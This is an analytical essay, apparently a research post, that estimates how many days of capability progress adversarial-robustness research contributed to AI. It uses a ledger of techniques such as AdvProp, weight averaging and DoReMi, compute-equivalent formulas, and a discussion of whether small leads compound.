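Converting a small accuracy gain into an equivalent increase in compute is harder, because the answer depends on how else the developer would have improved accuracy. Moving from ordinary B6 to ordinary B7 added 0.3 points of accuracy and roughly doubled the compute per pass, so by that route a 0.3-point gain is worth a factor of 2 in compute. But pretraining EfficientNetV2-L on a larger public dataset added 1.1 points with about 8% more training time. If the gain scales proportionally, 0.3 points would take only about 2% more. A developer will choose the route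 that takes less compute, so a 0.3-point gain is worth closer to a factor of 1.02 than a factor of 2, at least while more data are available.

The next step converts the gain into time. Suppose better algorithms multiply what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute by *P* each year. After *t* years the factor is *P*ᵗ, so a single gain of *G* equals the progress of log *G* / log *P* years. If robustness research deserves a share *s* of the credit, then

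$$\text{contribution in years}=s\times\frac{\log G}{\log P}.$$

The base of the logarithm makes no difference. The gains from independent methods multiply, so their logarithms add, and a developer can calculate each method's contribution separately and sum them.

Take a purely hypothetical case in which robustness-related methods together have a gain of 1.05, robustness research deserves half the credit, and algorithms improve threefold each year:

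$$0.5\times\frac{\ln 1.05}{\ln 3}=0.5\times\frac{0.0488}{1.0986}\approx 0.022.$$

This is about 2% of a year, or eight days. It is a one-time shift covering the whole history of the field, so robustness research would not add another eight days each year.

### The ledger

The table lists the origin, adoption and measured effect of each technique. The last column is a judgement, based mainly on whether similar methods already existed or other developers reached the same result another way.

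| Technique | Origin | Adoption | Measured effect on ordinary performance | Chance that others would have found it or an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training for robust image models | Robustness | Academic only | Loss of about 1 to 6 points on ImageNet | No gain to replace |
| AdvProp | Accuracy, using a robustness method | Adopted, then dropped | 0.2 to 0.7 points at 3 to 7 times the compute; 0 to 0.3 for a faster version at equal compute | Low for the method, high for the gain |
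| Embedding attacks (FreeLB, SMART, SiFT) | Accuracy and robustness together | Academic only in frontier pretraining; SiFT in a leading benchmark entry | 0.3 points on GLUE for RoBERTa with FreeLB; unknown for SiFT | Low for the method, high for the gain |
| Embedding noise (NEFTune) | Better chat answers, partly based on FreeLB | In Yi's chat models, below the frontier | More popular answers; no gain in knowledge or reasoning | High |
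| AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix | Robustness | Academic only | No gain in leading recipes | No gain to replace |
| Mixup and CutMix | Mainly regularisation, possibly some robustness | In released ImageNet recipes, but not in CLIP | 6.0 points for DeiT, without retuning | High |
| WiSE-FT, model soups, WARM and WARP | Mixed, mostly robustness | In Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, in various forms | 0.22 points for a record image model; unknown for Gemma | High |
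| Group DRO, used through DoReMi | Robustness | Academic only in open recipes; unknown at Google | 2.6 times fewer steps than with an untuned data mixture; no clear gain over a tuned one | High |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Generalisation | Academic only | Mixed | Not counted |
| Training on attack prompts | Robustness | In released frontier recipes | About zero, possibly a small loss | No gain to replace |

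Few robustness techniques have both been adopted and shown a measured gain in capability. Training on attack prompts has the strongest evidence of adoption but no measured gain. DoReMi has the largest measured gain of any robustness method but no confirmed use in a frontier model. Mixup and CutMix were adopted and had a large effect, but they count mainly as regularisers rather than robustness methods.

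Weight averaging across independent runs, which Google used in released language models, is therefore the best candidate for a spillover. But the robustness papers deserve only part of the credit, because they built on older averaging methods and on general research into how networks train.

### A range for the estimate

No entry in the ledger has a compute-equivalent gain measured in a frontier training recipe, so every value in the table below is an assumption. All three cases assume threefold progress per year.

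| Case | Assumed gain | Share credited to robustness research | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.01, from weight averaging | 25% | 0.8 days |
| Central | 1.05, mostly from weight averaging | 50% | 8 days |
| High | 1.43, from weight averaging (1.10) and data weighting (1.30) | 50% | 59 days |

In the low case, averaging independent runs adds almost no capability beyond what the older moving averages gave. This is plausible for image models, given the small gain from the ViT-G soup.

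The high case depends mainly on DoReMi. It assumes that closed developers used DoReMi's method of choosing data and that this method beat a carefully tuned mixture by a factor of 1.3. Without those assumptions, the gain of 1.10 from averaging would contribute 16 days. Robustness research gets only half the credit for data weighting because Sang Michael Xie and colleagues had to turn a method for protecting the worst-off group into one for faster pretraining.

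DoReMi's headline 2.6-fold gain came from a comparison with an untuned data mixture. Frontier developers tune their mixtures carefully, so even a 1.3-fold gain would be surprising. Taking the 2.6-fold gain at face value and crediting it entirely to robustness research would give a much larger estimate of more than ten months of progress.

The assumed rate of progress matters less. In the central case, the contribution is 13 days of progress if algorithms improve twofold each year, 6 days if fourfold and 4 days if tenfold, because faster general progress produces the same gain in less time.

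The formula assigns credit for what happened, which is not the same as measuring how much sooner it happened. If other researchers would have found an equivalent method a year later, the lead disappears after that year. With a probability *r* that this would have happened by now, the expected lasting acceleration is

$$(1-r)\times s\times\frac{\log G}{\log P}.$$

At *r* = 80%, the central case falls from 8 days to less than 2, and the high case from 59 days to 12. A high *r* seems reasonable because developers have substitutes for both techniques, such as distillation for weight averaging and regression for data weighting.

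### Whether a small lead grows

Some safety researchers object that even a small early advance can have large consequences. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the argument that speeding up capabilities hardly matters if others would soon do the same work, and contends that the downsides are much greater than they appear. Critics also point out that few people work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious in hindsight may go unused for years.

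The long-run effect of a one-time gain depends on how much past progress speeds up further progress. If algorithms improve by a constant factor *P* each year, a one-time gain of *G* brings every later milestone forward by log *G* / log *P* years. Capability is higher by the same factor at every later date, but the lead in time never grows, so an eight-day lead in 2020 is still eight days in 2030.

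A lead does grow if better AI speeds up AI research itself. In a simple model of this, the rate of improvement rises with the square of the current level *A*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^2.$$

Here *A* would become infinite after a further 1/(*kA*) years. That date can stand for the point at which progress becomes extremely fast, since no real quantity becomes infinite. A gain of *G* multiplies *A* by *G*, which removes a fraction 1 − 1/*G* of the remaining time. Half the credit for a gain of 1.05 corresponds to a factor of √1.05, or about 1.025, which removes 2.4% of the remaining time. That is 88 days if ten years remain and about 18 days if two years remain.

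The second model fits only if AI systems do much of the research that improves them. People did that research for most of the period in which these techniques appeared, so the constant-factor model probably approximates past spillover better. It may be less accurate for new techniques.

Some of the lead may also disappear later, because building data centres, training researchers and developing products take time, and a better algorithm does not speed them up as much. A developer who reaches a milestone early may then have to wait longer for the next one.

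### Comparison with broader estimates

The threefold rate is an assumption, but broader accounts of AI progress suggest it is roughly right. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* attributes slightly more of overall progress to software improvements in pretraining and post-training combined than to growth in compute. In their 2025 work on scarce data, Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. Together, these suggest that software progress is worth a little more than a fourfold increase in compute each year, which would reduce the central estimate to about six days. This is only a rough check, because the two sources may cover different periods and measure compute differently.

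According to the same presentation, developers can often devise post-training improvements without large computational experiments. This matters for weight averaging, the ledger's most important entry, because Google's language models used its newer forms in post-training. Averaging existing models takes little compute to try, so another team could easily have found that it works. But few teams had the compute to test adversarial pretraining at scale, so a useful version of it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

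Some recent pretraining experiments report savings in data rather than compute, so their figures may not fit into the formula. The masking method of Xu and colleagues gave about the same benefit as 1.3 times as much unique data, but it processes every batch twice. A developer with enough fresh text could instead train on 1.3 times as much of it for 1.3 times the compute, so the method's compute-equivalent gain would be roughly 1.3/2, or 0.65. The 5.17-fold data saving that Kim and colleagues reported also requires a great deal of extra compute. Such methods are valuable when text is scarce, but counting their data savings as compute savings would exaggerate their effect.

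Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes him as expecting incidental capabilities progress from safety research as a whole to be "a small part of total progress". He argues that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF and that others were increasingly certain to develop RLHF anyway, which is the same consideration as *r* in the formula above.

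According to a rough calculation from the same debate, overall AI progress would speed up by less than 1% if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects. Even an extra 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only 3%, because compute is also a bottleneck and many researchers would duplicate each other's work.

One percent of the 12 years from the 2014 paper on adversarial examples to 2026 is 44 days. The central estimate of eight days, about 0.2%, is well within that limit, but the high case of 59 days exceeds it. The two calculations cover different work, since robustness is only one part of safety research and many people who work on robustness have no particular interest in AI safety. The 1% figure is also a guess from general considerations, not based on data about individual techniques.

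### What the ledger leaves out

The most obvious gap in the estimate is unpublished training methods, and the high case includes a guess for only one. Because the formula uses a logarithm, there is a limit to how much such methods could raise the estimate. If robustness research gets half the credit for its methods, they would need to have produced a combined gain of a factor of 9 for it to have contributed a full year of progress. A hidden gain that large is hard to reconcile with the small gains in published experiments, most of which disappear at equal compute or with more data.

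Robustness research also teaches skills that researchers may later use to build more capable models. For example, someone who has run adversarial training on a billion images has learned to manage large training runs. Moves from capabilities research to robustness are easier to document. Quoc Le and Mingxing Tan designed efficient image networks before they worked on AdvProp, so the project occupied two leading capabilities researchers for a time. The net effect on capability could be positive or negative.

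Robustness benchmarks may also have contributed to capability. Scores on ImageNet-A and ANLI closely track general capability, so a developer who uses such a test to choose between training recipes may end up with a more capable model without adopting any robustness technique. But developers have many other difficult tests, so the absence of one or two would probably have made little difference.

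Adversarially collected data could add more to capability. A developer can train on examples like those in ANLI, collect new ones that fool the improved model, and repeat. The current model gets each new example wrong, so it may learn more from it than from an ordinary example. This resembles training on attack prompts, but answering these examples correctly requires better understanding, while a safety example might require only a refusal.

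Hendrycks raised this concern in an Effective Altruism Forum comment, posted as Dan H, about a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He argued that people should compare the project with earlier work by Meta and others on adversarially collected text data such as ANLI. He had not seen experiments showing that this line of research could have limited side effects on capability. The ledger has no entry for adversarially collected data because published recipes seldom reveal how much of a model's training data came from people or programs looking for its mistakes. If frontier developers use a lot of such data, and took the idea from robustness research, the central estimate is too low.

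The tally also leaves out the compute and staff time that companies put into defending their assistants. Some of this would otherwise have gone into improving capability, so counting it would lower the total. The gain is only eight days, which is small enough that this loss could cancel it.
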